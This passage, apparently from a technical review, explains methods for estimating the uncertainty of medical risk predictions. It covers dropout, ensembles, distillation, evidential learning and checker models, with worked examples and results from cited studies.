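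Monte Carlo dropout needs even less work. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at every step so that the network doesn't depend on just a few of them. Normally the software switches every unit back on for predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on and running the network many times on the same patient. The average of the results is the prediction, and their spread is its uncertainty. Each random pattern of missing units acts as a draw from an approximate posterior.

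Dropout exposes predictions that depend on large contributions cancelling out, because their outputs spread more widely when units are removed. Suppose the gap between the two logits is the sum of contributions from four units, and dropout removes each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest to compensate. For one patient the contributions are all 0.5, and for another they are 4, −3, 2 and −1. Both sets add up to 2, so without dropout both patients get a plain confidence of 0.88. With dropout, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, which is 1 for the first patient and about 5.5 for the second.

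It also makes the size of the spread partly the developer's choice. With the same weights, patients and data, lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.2 would halve both standard deviations. Gal and Ghahramani proved that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a well-known Bayesian model. The proof gives the method a theoretical basis, but it does not show that the approximation is close, and it does not cover networks with dropout in only some layers.

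Variational weights and dropout usually capture only small variations on one solution, which Gillis and Trappenberg consider the main reason both tend to do worse than ensembles. Training a network resembles walking downhill in a landscape where height is the training error. The landscape has many separate valleys, and networks in different valleys can fit the data equally well in different ways. Both methods usually describe the floor of a single valley and leave out the others, so they tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

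A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) measures distance from the training data instead of disagreement between draws. It makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalization, limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the differences between inputs, so patients with unusual data are still far from the others at the last layer. The second makes the last layer approximate a Gaussian process, which returns a variance v along with each logit. This variance is small near the training patients and grows with distance.

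The software uses the variance to make the probabilities less extreme. With two classes, a common formula divides the gap between the logits by √(1 + πv ÷ 8), where v is the variance. If the gap is 2, the confidence is 0.88 for a patient close to the training data with v = 0.1, but 0.66 for a distant patient with v = 20. This takes a single run of the network. But the developer has to train the network this way from the start, and every layer has to preserve the distances. The standard attention layers in transformers, the design behind most current language models, don't preserve them.

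### Training several models

A deep ensemble is the most direct way to reach several valleys. The developer trains M networks on the same data, each from a different random start and usually with the patients in a different order, and averages their probabilities. Developers commonly use five networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. Five networks need about five times as much storage as one, and about five times as much computation for both training and prediction.

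Averaging the models' predictions is useful in itself. The usual training penalty is −ln of the probability given to what happened, and the averaged prediction's penalty is never larger than the average of the models' penalties. For patient L, the five models' penalties average 1.10 and the ensemble's penalty is 0.69, whether or not the patient turns out to have the disease.

This makes it easy to confuse two uses of an ensemble: measuring disagreement and improving the average prediction. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, built five small networks to predict death in intensive care and used the entropy of their averaged prediction as the trust estimate. They did the same with the average of 100 Monte Carlo dropout runs. With two classes, entropy ranks patients exactly as confidence does, so this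 score reflects only the confidence of the average and would treat patients K and L alike. When a study reports that an ensemble beats a single model, it is worth checking whether the score measured disagreement or only benefited from a better average.

Bootstrap ensembles vary the training data instead of the starting point. Each model gets a random sample of the training patients, drawn with replacement until it is as large as the original set. Some patients appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all. This method suits logistic regression, whose training error has a single minimum. Without resampling, five logistic regressions would reach the same coefficients from any starting point, so they would never disagree, however little data there was. For neural networks, resampling adds some variety but leaves each one with fewer distinct patients to learn from.

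Nothing in a deep ensemble guarantees that its members will disagree where data are scarce. Anchored ensembles try to build this in. Each network draws its own random set of anchor weights from the prior, and training adds a penalty for moving away from them. In the simplest case, one number to estimate with squared error, the result is a weighted average of the data and the anchor:

estimate = (n × average of the data + λ × anchor) ÷ (n + λ)

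Here n is the number of patients and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 30% of patients of some type have the disease, λ is 5, and two models have anchors of 0.1 and 0.9. With five such patients, the models' estimates are 0.20 and 0.60. With 500, they are 0.298 and 0.306. The disagreement caused by the anchors shrinks as data accumulate, much as a Bayesian posterior narrows with more evidence. For full-sized networks, it matches the posterior only approximately.

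| Method | Source of the variation | Training cost | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational weights | Random draws from learned bell curves | About 2 | One run per draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random removal of units | 1 | One run per draw |
| SNGP | None; variance comes from distance | Slightly above 1 | One run |
| Deep ensemble | Random start and order of patients | M | M runs |
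| Bootstrap ensemble | Random sample of patients | M | M runs |
| Anchored ensemble | Random anchors | M | M runs |

Training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one ordinary network. Some methods reduce this, but Gillis and Trappenberg write that many of them produce members that are too similar. BatchEnsemble, for example, shares one large set of weights among its members and gives each only a small adjustment, and the members turn out to be nearly identical.

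### Unstable risks and effective sample size

Medical statisticians call the same problem instability and have studied it mostly in regression models. They ask how much a patient's predicted risk would change if the developers had recruited different patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that developers should quantify and report this for individual predictions. They built two models of 30-day mortality after a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from a random 500 of them, and refitted each to 10,000 bootstrap samples. For one patient, the model built from 500 patients gave a risk of 0.24, but 95% of its refitted versions gave risks between about 0.08 and 0.58. A doctor might reasonably choose quite different treatments at the two ends of that range.

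Variation among the bootstrap models can change the best estimate as well as the interval around it. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he would not choose the biopsy. Because the two estimates are so close, the example mostly shows that a decision should depend little on a point estimate near the threshold.

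A data set that looks large can still be too small to give stable risk estimates for individual patients. *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores* found high instability in cardiovascular risk models built from 10,000 patients or fewer, a size typical of several models in use. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* gives an example with 456 patients in which the calibration curves look fairly stable, but the plausible risks for some individuals range from about 0 to 1. This can happen because calibration is measured across groups of patients, where individual errors can cancel out.

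An interval may be hard for a patient to interpret. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert it into a number of people. If a doctor observed N similar patients, each with risk p, the share who had the event would vary from one group of N to another with variance p(1 − p) ÷ N. The effective sample size is the N that makes this equal to the variance of the model's prediction:

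effective sample size = p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the predicted risk

For the two heart disease patients from Kompa and colleagues, this gives effective sample sizes of 43 (0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.076²) and 9.7 (0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.153²). *Effective sample size* (2023) introduced the measure for regression models and suggests telling a patient that "this number is effectively based on 55 patients like you".

Thomassen and colleagues extended the measure to machine learning by refitting the model 200 times. For each refit, they keep every patient's features, simulate new outcomes from the original model's predicted risks, and train a new model on these outcomes. The hospital stores the 200 models and runs them all on each new patient to obtain the variance. The researchers tried this with five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients and measured AUROC on 17,796 patients from other countries.

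| Model | AUROC | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (regression that shrinks its coefficients) | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 0.82 | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (an average of decision trees) | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

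The differences in the other three columns don't show up in the AUROC column. The random forest's median of 4 is startling, but Thomassen and colleagues used default settings for that model to save computing time, and better tuning might have made it more stable.

The effective sample size of 63,125 can exceed the 23,034 patients in the data set because, for a given variance of the logit, effective sample size rises as the predicted risk approaches zero. In logistic regression, the variance of the predicted risk p is roughly [p(1 − p)]² × v, where v is the variance of the logit. (*A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* shows how to calculate v from the patient's features without refitting the model.) The effective sample size is then 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)v]. If v is 0.01, this is 400 patients at a risk of 50% but about 10,000 at a risk of 1%. The highest values in the study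 did belong to patients with very low predicted risks.

A large effective sample size shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that ignored every feature and gave all 23,034 patients the average death rate would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for every patient. Logistic regression does well on this measure partly because its equation is rigid, so a patient's prediction draws on data from people who are not much like them. Thomassen and colleagues state that the number means what it appears to mean only if the model is correct. They also expect patients to ask who the similar people were, for example whether any of them were women.

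### When the models agree and are wrong

Models that learn from the same patients can all make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to measure. If five networks learn about breast cancer only from women's records, all five may give a man the same wrong prognosis. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports close agreement without data even in a very simple test, where 27 small networks learned to separate two crescents of points. The networks agreed closely in part of the empty space between the crescents, where they had no data. An SNGP had high uncertainty there, and it also missed fewer of the hospital records that the researchers had deliberately scrambled.

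Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much variation in predictions an ensemble can miss when all its members are built the same way. They predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant for 100 patients in Leuven, Belgium. They first refitted one model to different samples of training patients. They then also varied the modelling method (33 versions), the definitions of the measurements and the handling of missing data (6 versions), and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). This gave 594 combinations, each fitted to 100 samples, for a total of 59,400 models.

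| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the 95% range, new samples only | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Models that disagree with the majority decision, new samples only | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority decision, all variations | 12% | 11% |

The decision is whether the risk reaches 10%, a common threshold for this diagnosis. With 10,000 training patients and one way of building the model, the average 95% range of a patient's predicted risk was 0.04, and a bootstrap ensemble would have reported only this range. With all the variations in model building included, the average range was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. Average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout.

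The 0.39 probably overstates how uncertain a hospital in Leuven should be, because some of the models learned only from patients in Rome or Malmö, and the hospital would prefer a model trained on its own patients. The large training sets were also synthetic, generated from at most about 1,000 real patients per hospital. But every model used the same six features, and Barreñada and colleagues think they left out enough other choices to make the true uncertainty even larger.

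Defenders of ensembles can accept all of this and use disagreement only as a warning. High disagreement is a good reason to distrust a prediction, whatever else the models have missed, but low disagreement does not show that the prediction is safe. Barreñada and colleagues themselves suggest that a system could start by abstaining when the effective sample size is below 10. It would then abstain on the second heart disease patient, whose effective sample size of 9.7 is just under that threshold.

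Developers can also make the members less alike by mixing types of model, feature definitions and hospitals, though this takes more work and more data. Adding more copies of the same network does not help much. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2025 finding that it may help even less as networks get larger, because very large networks can already behave like ensembles, so separately trained copies disagree less than one would expect from their number.

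### Whether the two kinds of doubt can be separated

As the mammography example showed, the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on the model and its inputs, even though the split between expected entropy and mutual information looks exact. The labels also depend on the method, since changing the dropout rate changes the estimated epistemic uncertainty even when the data stay the same.

The two quantities also tend to rise together. Dusenberry and colleagues found that both disagreement between their networks and the death rate increased steadily with patients' age. Part of the reason is that models have little room to differ when they all predict a risk near zero, and more room when the risks are closer to 50%. Older patients might therefore show more disagreement even if the training data covered them as well as younger ones.

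Mutual information can also be small when the models differ in ways a doctor would care about. Suppose five models give a patient risks of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. The mutual information is 0.07 nats, less than a quarter of patient L's 0.29, because each model's prediction is uncertain and most of the total entropy is therefore expected entropy. But a treatment that is wrong at a risk of 30% may be clearly right at 70%. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss alternatives that compare the models in pairs. These are more sensitive to disagreement, but one common version becomes infinite if one model gives an outcome zero probability and another does not.

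A hospital does not need the split for deferral. It can use the averaged probability to find likely errors, and count how many models fall on each side of the treatment threshold to find unstable decisions. Riley and colleagues propose this kind of count, and Dusenberry and colleagues and Barreñada and colleagues each used a version of it. With a threshold of 0.4, two of the five models in the last example fall on the no-treatment side and three on the treatment side. A doctor can understand this count without knowing information theory. The split is still useful to developers deciding whether to collect more records or add a new measurement, although a large mutual information only suggests that more records would help, and they would have to collect some to find out.

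## The case for distillation: one network trained to report another's uncertainty

With an ensemble of five, a hospital has to run five networks for every patient, which may be too slow or expensive if it reads scans on its own computers. With distillation, it runs only the student, a single network trained to imitate the ensemble. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) reports that, on the same hardware, a prediction took 11.5 milliseconds with an ensemble of five and 2.3 with a distilled student. Developers still have to train the ensemble first, so distillation saves computation only at prediction.

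Random network distillation also has a student and a teacher, but the teacher is a network with random weights, and the student's failure to match it signals that a patient is unusual. A student that matched its teacher on every patient, which is the ideal in ensemble distillation, could not flag unusual patients here.

### Imitating the average

In the simplest form of ensemble distillation, the training target for each patient is the ensemble's average prediction p̄. If the student predicts q, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

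loss = Σ p̄(y) ln(p̄(y) ÷ q(y)), summed over outcomes

A student network learns more from an average risk of 0.8 than from the label "disease", which helps explain why students often predict better than networks of the same size trained on the labels alone.

But the average omits how much the models disagree. In the previous section, five models all gave patient K a risk of 0.5, while they gave patient L risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so a student that learns its targets perfectly predicts 0.5 for both patients. More training cannot help it tell them apart, because their targets are the same.

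This may not matter much for deferral, because deferral can rely on the averaged probability, which the student has learned. The loss is more serious for a hospital that wants to find unstable decisions or unfamiliar patients.

### Imitating the disagreement

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) proposes a student that describes the whole spread of the ensemble's predictions. The student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, with one positive parameter, α, for each diagnosis. The average probability of a diagnosis is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, α₀. A larger α₀ means the predictions lie closer together.

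The student needs no extra outputs for this, because each α is the exponential of a logit. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, heart failure and neither give parameters of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and average probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as softmax would give. Adding 3 to every logit leaves these averages unchanged but raises the sum of the parameters, α₀, from 11 to 223, which represents much closer agreement among the ensemble's members. The Dirichlet student uses this sum, which softmax discards, to express how much the members disagree.

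Developers run all M members of the ensemble on each training patient and choose the student's weights to make the members' predictions as probable as possible under the Dirichlet. For one patient, the loss is:

loss = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σ ln Γ(α_k) − (1/M) Σ Σ (α_k − 1) ln p_m(k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and p_m(k) is the probability that member m gives to diagnosis k. After training, a single run of the student gives all three kinds of uncertainty. With p_k = α_k ÷ α₀, they are:

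total = −Σ p_k ln p_k

aleatoric = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ p_k ψ(α_k + 1)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The function ψ, called digamma, is the slope of ln Γ. With only two outcomes the Dirichlet is a Beta distribution, and we can fit one to patient L by matching the mean and variance of the five risks, which are 0.5 and 0.128. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β has variance mean × (1 − mean) ÷ (α + β + 1), so α + β is 0.25 ÷ 0.128 − 1 = 0.953. Because the mean is 0.5, the two parameters are equal, at about 0.48 each. Parameters below 1 give a U-shaped distribution with most of the predictions near 0 or 1, which suits this patient's five risks.

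The training loss picks a different Beta distribution, with both parameters at about 0.78, because it maximises probability instead of matching the variance.

| Patient L | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five models | 0.693 | 0.399 | 0.294 |
| Beta matched to mean and variance | 0.693 | 0.378 | 0.315 |
| Beta chosen by the training loss | 0.693 | 0.462 | 0.231 |

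Either version separates patient L from patient K, but the epistemic number is only approximate even with perfect training. The Dirichlet also has a limited range of shapes, so it cannot describe, for example, three separate clusters at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

Patient K causes a different problem. All five predictions are identical, so the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow and never reaches a minimum. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly cause a similar problem, because the members then agree on nearly every training case. Fathullah and Gales could not use distribution distillation with their network for this reason, and *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) also reports that training with a Dirichlet failed to converge. Malinin and colleagues made training more stable by starting at a high temperature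 and lowering it gradually. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) instead fits a Dirichlet to the ensemble's predictions for each case and trains the student to match it. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) replaces the Dirichlet with a normal distribution over the logits, and also covers numerical outcomes, such as a future blood pressure.

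Malinin and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an ensemble of 100 networks. The last row of the table shows how well uncertainty separated these photographs from pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes in another dataset. The row uses epistemic uncertainty for the ensemble and the distribution student.

| | Single network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Distribution student |
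|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Ranking of errors by confidence (100 is perfect) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar pictures | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 |

Both students recovered more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. At spotting unfamiliar pictures, the student trained on the ensemble's average prediction was slightly worse than an ordinary network, while the student trained on the distribution of predictions recovered about two-thirds of the ensemble's advantage. This result is the best argument for training a student on the ensemble's disagreement. The case is weaker for ranking errors, where even the full ensemble improved the score only from 72.5 to 75.0.

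### Other ways to report the spread

A student can also have a separate output for uncertainty. In *DUDES*, Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues (2023) trained ten networks to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They then trained a student with one output for the label and another for the standard deviation of the ten networks' probabilities for the chosen label. For our two patients, the target for the uncertainty output would be 0 for K and 0.36 for L, so the student would distinguish them without a Dirichlet.

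The student's average uncertainty came within 0.01 of the ensemble's for ten of the 19 kinds of object. The largest gap was for bicycles, at 0.150 against 0.108. These are averages over many pixels, so errors on individual pixels could cancel out. That makes them weak evidence that the student is unsure in the same places as the ensemble.

Hydra, a 2020 design, gives each ensemble member its own small output branch and shares the rest of the network among the branches. A good Hydra student would return all five of patient L's risks, whatever their pattern. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, found that matching branches to members was not enough to keep the branches different when training the whole network at once, so they added a penalty for branches with similar weights.

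Fathullah and Gales introduced self-distribution distillation, which needs no separate ensemble. During training, the software runs the network's last layer several times, adding random noise to its input each time, and the slightly different predictions that result serve as the teacher. The same layer without noise serves as the student, and its logits supply the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The training loss adds the usual penalty for wrong predictions to a penalty for any mismatch between the Dirichlet and the noisy predictions. The finished network has the same number of parameters as an ordinary one and takes the same time to run.

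On CIFAR-100, self-distillation raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.7% and lowered the ECE from 0.120 to 0.025. The ensemble of five reached 79.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.014. Temperature scaling might also have removed much of the ordinary network's calibration error. The ordinary network's entropy distinguished the test photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.872 for the ensemble's entropy. The self-distilled network reached 0.877 with its aleatoric estimate but only 0.812 with its epistemic one. Unfamiliar pictures should raise epistemic uncertainty, so this is another reason not to take the two labels literally. The size of the spread also depends on how much noise the developer adds, just as it depends on the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout.

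### Evidential deep learning: a Dirichlet without a teacher

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output the same kind of distribution directly from patients' recorded outcomes. It needs no ensemble or injected noise, and each prediction takes one run of the network. Its users often interpret α₀ as an amount of evidence, roughly the number of similar patients supporting the prediction, much like the effective sample size in the previous section.

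Each patient has only one outcome, such as "disease", which has no spread for a network to learn. An ensemble gives the student five different risks for patient L, so the student can learn their spread. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analysed the two main types of training loss and found that neither determines the spread correctly.

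One type of loss scores only the average probability of the true outcome, −ln(α_y ÷ α₀), where α_y is the parameter for that outcome and α₀ is the sum of all the parameters. A Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.48 represents strong disagreement, and one with both at 500 represents near-perfect agreement, but both have an average of 0.5 and therefore a loss of 0.69. The network's starting weights can therefore determine which one it reports. Jürgens and colleagues trained the same network 40 times on the same made-up data and got widely varying parameters.

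The other type averages the loss over the distribution of probabilities, which gives ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y). The first Beta distribution then has a loss of 1.43 and the second still has 0.69, so training favours larger parameters. The loss is lowest when the distribution is a single point, which has no epistemic uncertainty, however few patients the developer has. In the experiment, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

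Developers usually prevent this collapse by adding a penalty for distributions that are too narrow. Jürgens and colleagues showed that the strength of the penalty fixes a budget of uncertainty for the training data as a whole, so the developer who sets it largely chooses how uncertain the network appears. They also found that the resulting uncertainty differed substantially from the actual variation across 100 resampled training sets, especially where there were no data.

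A defender can answer that deferral needs only a ranking, and a network might assign more uncertainty to unusual patients than to typical ones even if the numbers have no absolute meaning. Jürgens and colleagues accept that this probably explains why evidential methods do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that the methods can work in practice despite measuring uncertainty poorly. They suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which improves the estimates but loses some of the computational savings. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the method to search engine clicks and treats its output as a useful heuristic.

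*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) makes the more general point that the data contain no true value of epistemic uncertainty to compare an estimate with. That applies to ensembles too. But a distilled student has a definite target, the disagreement of a particular ensemble, and a developer can measure how closely the student matches it. An evidential network has no such target, so it is hard to justify reading α₀ as a number of patients.

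### Patients outside the distillation data

The main weakness of ensemble distillation is that the student learns the ensemble's uncertainty only on the data used for distillation. Suppose developers distil an ensemble using adults' chest X-rays. The five networks might disagree about a child's X-ray, but the student was never shown that disagreement, so nothing in its training makes it uncertain about such images.

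*Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2019) describes a student network trained to match the average of an ensemble's predictions. The student's probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's on photographs like those in its training set, but it was more confident than the ensemble on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes.

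Distribution distillation does not remove the problem. Malinin and colleagues distilled 100 networks trained on points in three spiral arms, a dataset simple enough to plot the uncertainty everywhere. The student reproduced the ensemble's uncertainty near the arms but had patches of low epistemic uncertainty far from them. Ensemble members also tend to disagree less on their own training data than on new data, so distilling on the training set gives the student examples with too little disagreement, even for ordinary patients.

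The obvious remedy is to distil on a wider range of inputs. When Malinin and colleagues added a ring of distant points to the training data, along with the ensemble's predictions for them, most of the false certainty disappeared. Englesson and Azizpour cropped and mirrored the training images and used the ensemble's prediction for each altered copy, instead of reusing its prediction for the original, as is usual. The student became noticeably less confident on the house numbers.

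These extra cases need no diagnoses, because the ensemble supplies the targets. A hospital could use unlabelled scans from other departments or scanners, which are far easier to collect than labelled ones. But someone has to anticipate which kinds of unfamiliar patients the hospital will see. And if the five networks all make the same mistake about those patients, the student will learn it too.

### Random network distillation

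Random network distillation detects unfamiliar patients by using a student network's failure outside its training data, which is a fault when the student is supposed to replace an ensemble.

The developer first creates a teacher network with random weights and never trains it. For each patient it returns a few numbers with no medical meaning. The developer then trains a student, usually with the same design but different starting weights, to reproduce those numbers for the patients in the training set. For a new patient, the software runs both networks and computes the average squared difference over their K outputs:

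novelty score = (1/K) Σ (student's output − teacher's output)²

Suppose K is 2. For a patient like many in the training set, the teacher returns 0.80 and −0.30, and the student returns 0.79 and −0.31, so the score is 0.0001. For an unusual patient, the teacher returns 1.4 and −0.9, but the student returns 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is 0.82. A hospital would defer patients whose scores exceed a threshold.

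The method needs no diagnoses and no access to the predictor, so a hospital could add it to purchased software if it had records similar to those used to train that software. But the score measures only how familiar the patient's data are. If patient K is a common type of patient whose outcome is equally likely to go either way, the score will be low despite that uncertainty. The score can therefore supplement plain confidence but not replace it.

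For years the method had little theory behind it. In February 2026, Zanger, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that in infinitely wide networks the score measures the same thing as the disagreement of an ensemble. During training, the output of such a network changes according to an exact formula. Members of an ensemble learn from the same outcomes, so they differ only in what training leaves behind of their random starting outputs. The error in random network distillation is what training leaves behind of the difference between two random networks, the teacher and the untrained student. That difference has twice the variance of one network's starting output, which gives:

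expected novelty score ÷ 2 = variance of the ensemble's predictions

The result also holds for small ensembles. Half the score from networks with K outputs each has the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks, so a pair of networks with four outputs each corresponds to an ensemble of five.

Neither of these matches a Bayesian posterior exactly, so Zanger and colleagues built a different teacher from the student's own starting weights and a second set of random weights. With this teacher, the error on each output is a random draw from the exact posterior for an infinitely wide network, centred on zero. Adding one of these errors to the network's average prediction gives one plausible prediction, and several outputs give several independent ones.

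The proof leaves out much of what makes real networks useful, including their ability to learn which features matter, such as the edge of a tumour. Learning these features changes which patients a real network treats as similar, whereas an infinitely wide network of this kind keeps the same measure of similarity throughout training. The variance in the formula therefore does not depend on the patients' outcomes. Two hospitals with identical scans but different diagnoses would get the same disagreement between networks, which is not generally true of real ensembles. The proof also assumes a squared-error loss, infinitely small training steps and a fixed data set, whereas developers of diagnostic models usually use a different loss and train on small batches.

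Zanger and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data with ten training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between the novelty score and the ensemble's variance shrank as the networks got wider. This supports the mathematics, but it remains unclear how closely the two agree in a network that reads X-rays.

### Tests on medical images

There is little clinical evidence for any of these methods. Most of the results above come from everyday photographs, street scenes or synthetic data points. The systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were the most common methods.

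Fadugba, Manescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation*, ran one of the few medical tests of distillation that measure calibration. They trained networks to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina and distilled the average of five networks into one student. They used two public collections, FIVES (200 test images) and DRIVE (20). Overlap in the table is the Dice score, which is 1 when the marked vessels match the expert's exactly.

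| Method | FIVES, overlap | FIVES, ECE | DRIVE, overlap | DRIVE, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.8857 | 0.0063 | 0.8052 | 0.0201 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.8905 | 0.0068 | 0.7895 | 0.0259 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.8850 | 0.0075 | 0.8158 | 0.0163 |
| Distilled student | 0.8817 | 0.0065 | 0.8141 | 0.0178 |

Fadugba and colleagues conclude that the student is a viable substitute for the ensemble, and the two have similar results. But on FIVES, the larger collection, the single network had the lowest calibration error and a better overlap than the student. The student had a lower average −ln of the probability given to the truth than the single network (0.0298 against 0.0324), and the ensemble scored 0.0273. On DRIVE, the student beat the single network and the ensemble but not Monte Carlo dropout, though 20 images are too few to settle the order.

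The calibration figures also average over all pixels, most of which are plainly background, so a low error is weak evidence of good calibration on the faint vessels where a doctor might want a warning. Because this student was trained to match only the average of the five networks' predictions, its output could not have shown how much they disagreed.

*Knowledge distillation with ensembles of convolutional neural networks for medical image segmentation* has stronger results for accuracy. On all three collections of chest, brain and heart scans, the students outlined anatomy significantly better than the best single member of the ensemble. They matched or beat the whole ensemble on the chest and brain scans, but the ensemble was better for most structures on the heart scans. These results are a good reason to use a student as the predictor, but they do not show that the student's uncertainty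 would identify the scans it gets wrong. The retinal study did not test this either. It also did not try its student on images unlike those used for distillation, and the results on photographs suggest that a student is most likely to be overconfident on such images.

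## The case for a separate model that checks the predictor

Suppose a network learns to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays mainly by the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. A patient whose lung has just collapsed has no drain yet, so the network may predict no collapse with high confidence. An ensemble trained on the same X-rays would probably share the error, and so would a student distilled from it. Jiang, Kim and colleagues point out in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) that a classifier "may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness". A separate model might catch the error if it uses other information or uses the same information differently.

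A hospital may also have little choice but to use a separate model. Purchased software may show only a label or a risk, which rules out dropout and any other method that needs the network's weights. Users rarely have the developer's training data either, because of patient privacy, as Myers, Ng and colleagues note in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (2020).

### An alternative risk model

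Myers and colleagues build a simple second risk model from summary statistics of the training data, and flag a prediction when the two models disagree. Write ŷ for the predictor's risk, and P for the second model's estimate of how often patients with that ŷ have the event. The unreliability score is:

U = |P − ŷ|

To find P for a model that predicts death, the software needs the average of every feature and the covariances (how the features vary together), separately for patients who died and patients who survived. It fits a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to each group. It then draws at least a million made-up patients from each distribution and runs them all through the predictor. Let β be the number of times more common a risk of ŷ is among the made-up deaths than among the made-up survivors, and let π be the overall death rate. Bayes' rule gives:

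P = βπ ÷ (βπ + 1 − π)

Suppose 7% of patients die and the predictor gives one patient a risk of 40%. Raising β from 5 to 8 then raises P from 0.27 to 0.38 and lowers U from 0.13 to 0.02.

The method works with any type of risk model and needs no individual patient records. But someone has to run millions of made-up patients through the predictor, which is easy with a published formula and may be impossible with a locked product.

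The formula also has a weakness that Myers and colleagues do not discuss. It always gives two patients with the same predicted risk the same unreliability score, however different they are, because P depends on the patient only through ŷ. The score is effectively a calibration check on each level of risk. Myers and colleagues first define a version that could tell the two patients apart, because it compares ŷ with an estimate from all the patient's features, but they use the ŷ-only version because it is easier to calculate.

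The researchers tested the score on data from the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events (GRACE), which covers patients admitted with a heart attack or unstable angina. The predictor being checked was the GRACE score, a widely used estimate of the risk of death within six months. The researchers calculated the summary statistics from 13,777 of the 43,063 patients and used the other 29,286 as the test pool. They drew 100 random samples from this pool, each a fifth of its size.

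Each group's Brier score was divided by the Brier score from giving everyone in the group its average risk, so that groups with different death rates could be compared. This ratio differed by a statistically significant but tiny amount between the more and less unreliable halves of the patients, with both values between about 0.89 and 0.91. The 1% of patients with the highest unreliability scores (above 0.11), about 59 per sample, had clearly larger errors and a lower AUROC, and the GRACE score underestimated their risk. The p-values overstate the evidence because they come from t-tests on repeated samples of the same patients, and drawing more samples would lower them without adding any patients.

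In a second test, on a model that predicts stroke in hospital, the most unreliable 1% of predictions again had a lower AUROC. Their average error was also larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients in that data set had a stroke.

Myers and colleagues warn that only high scores are informative. U is zero whenever the two estimates agree, and both can be wrong.

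### Comparing the answer with similar patients

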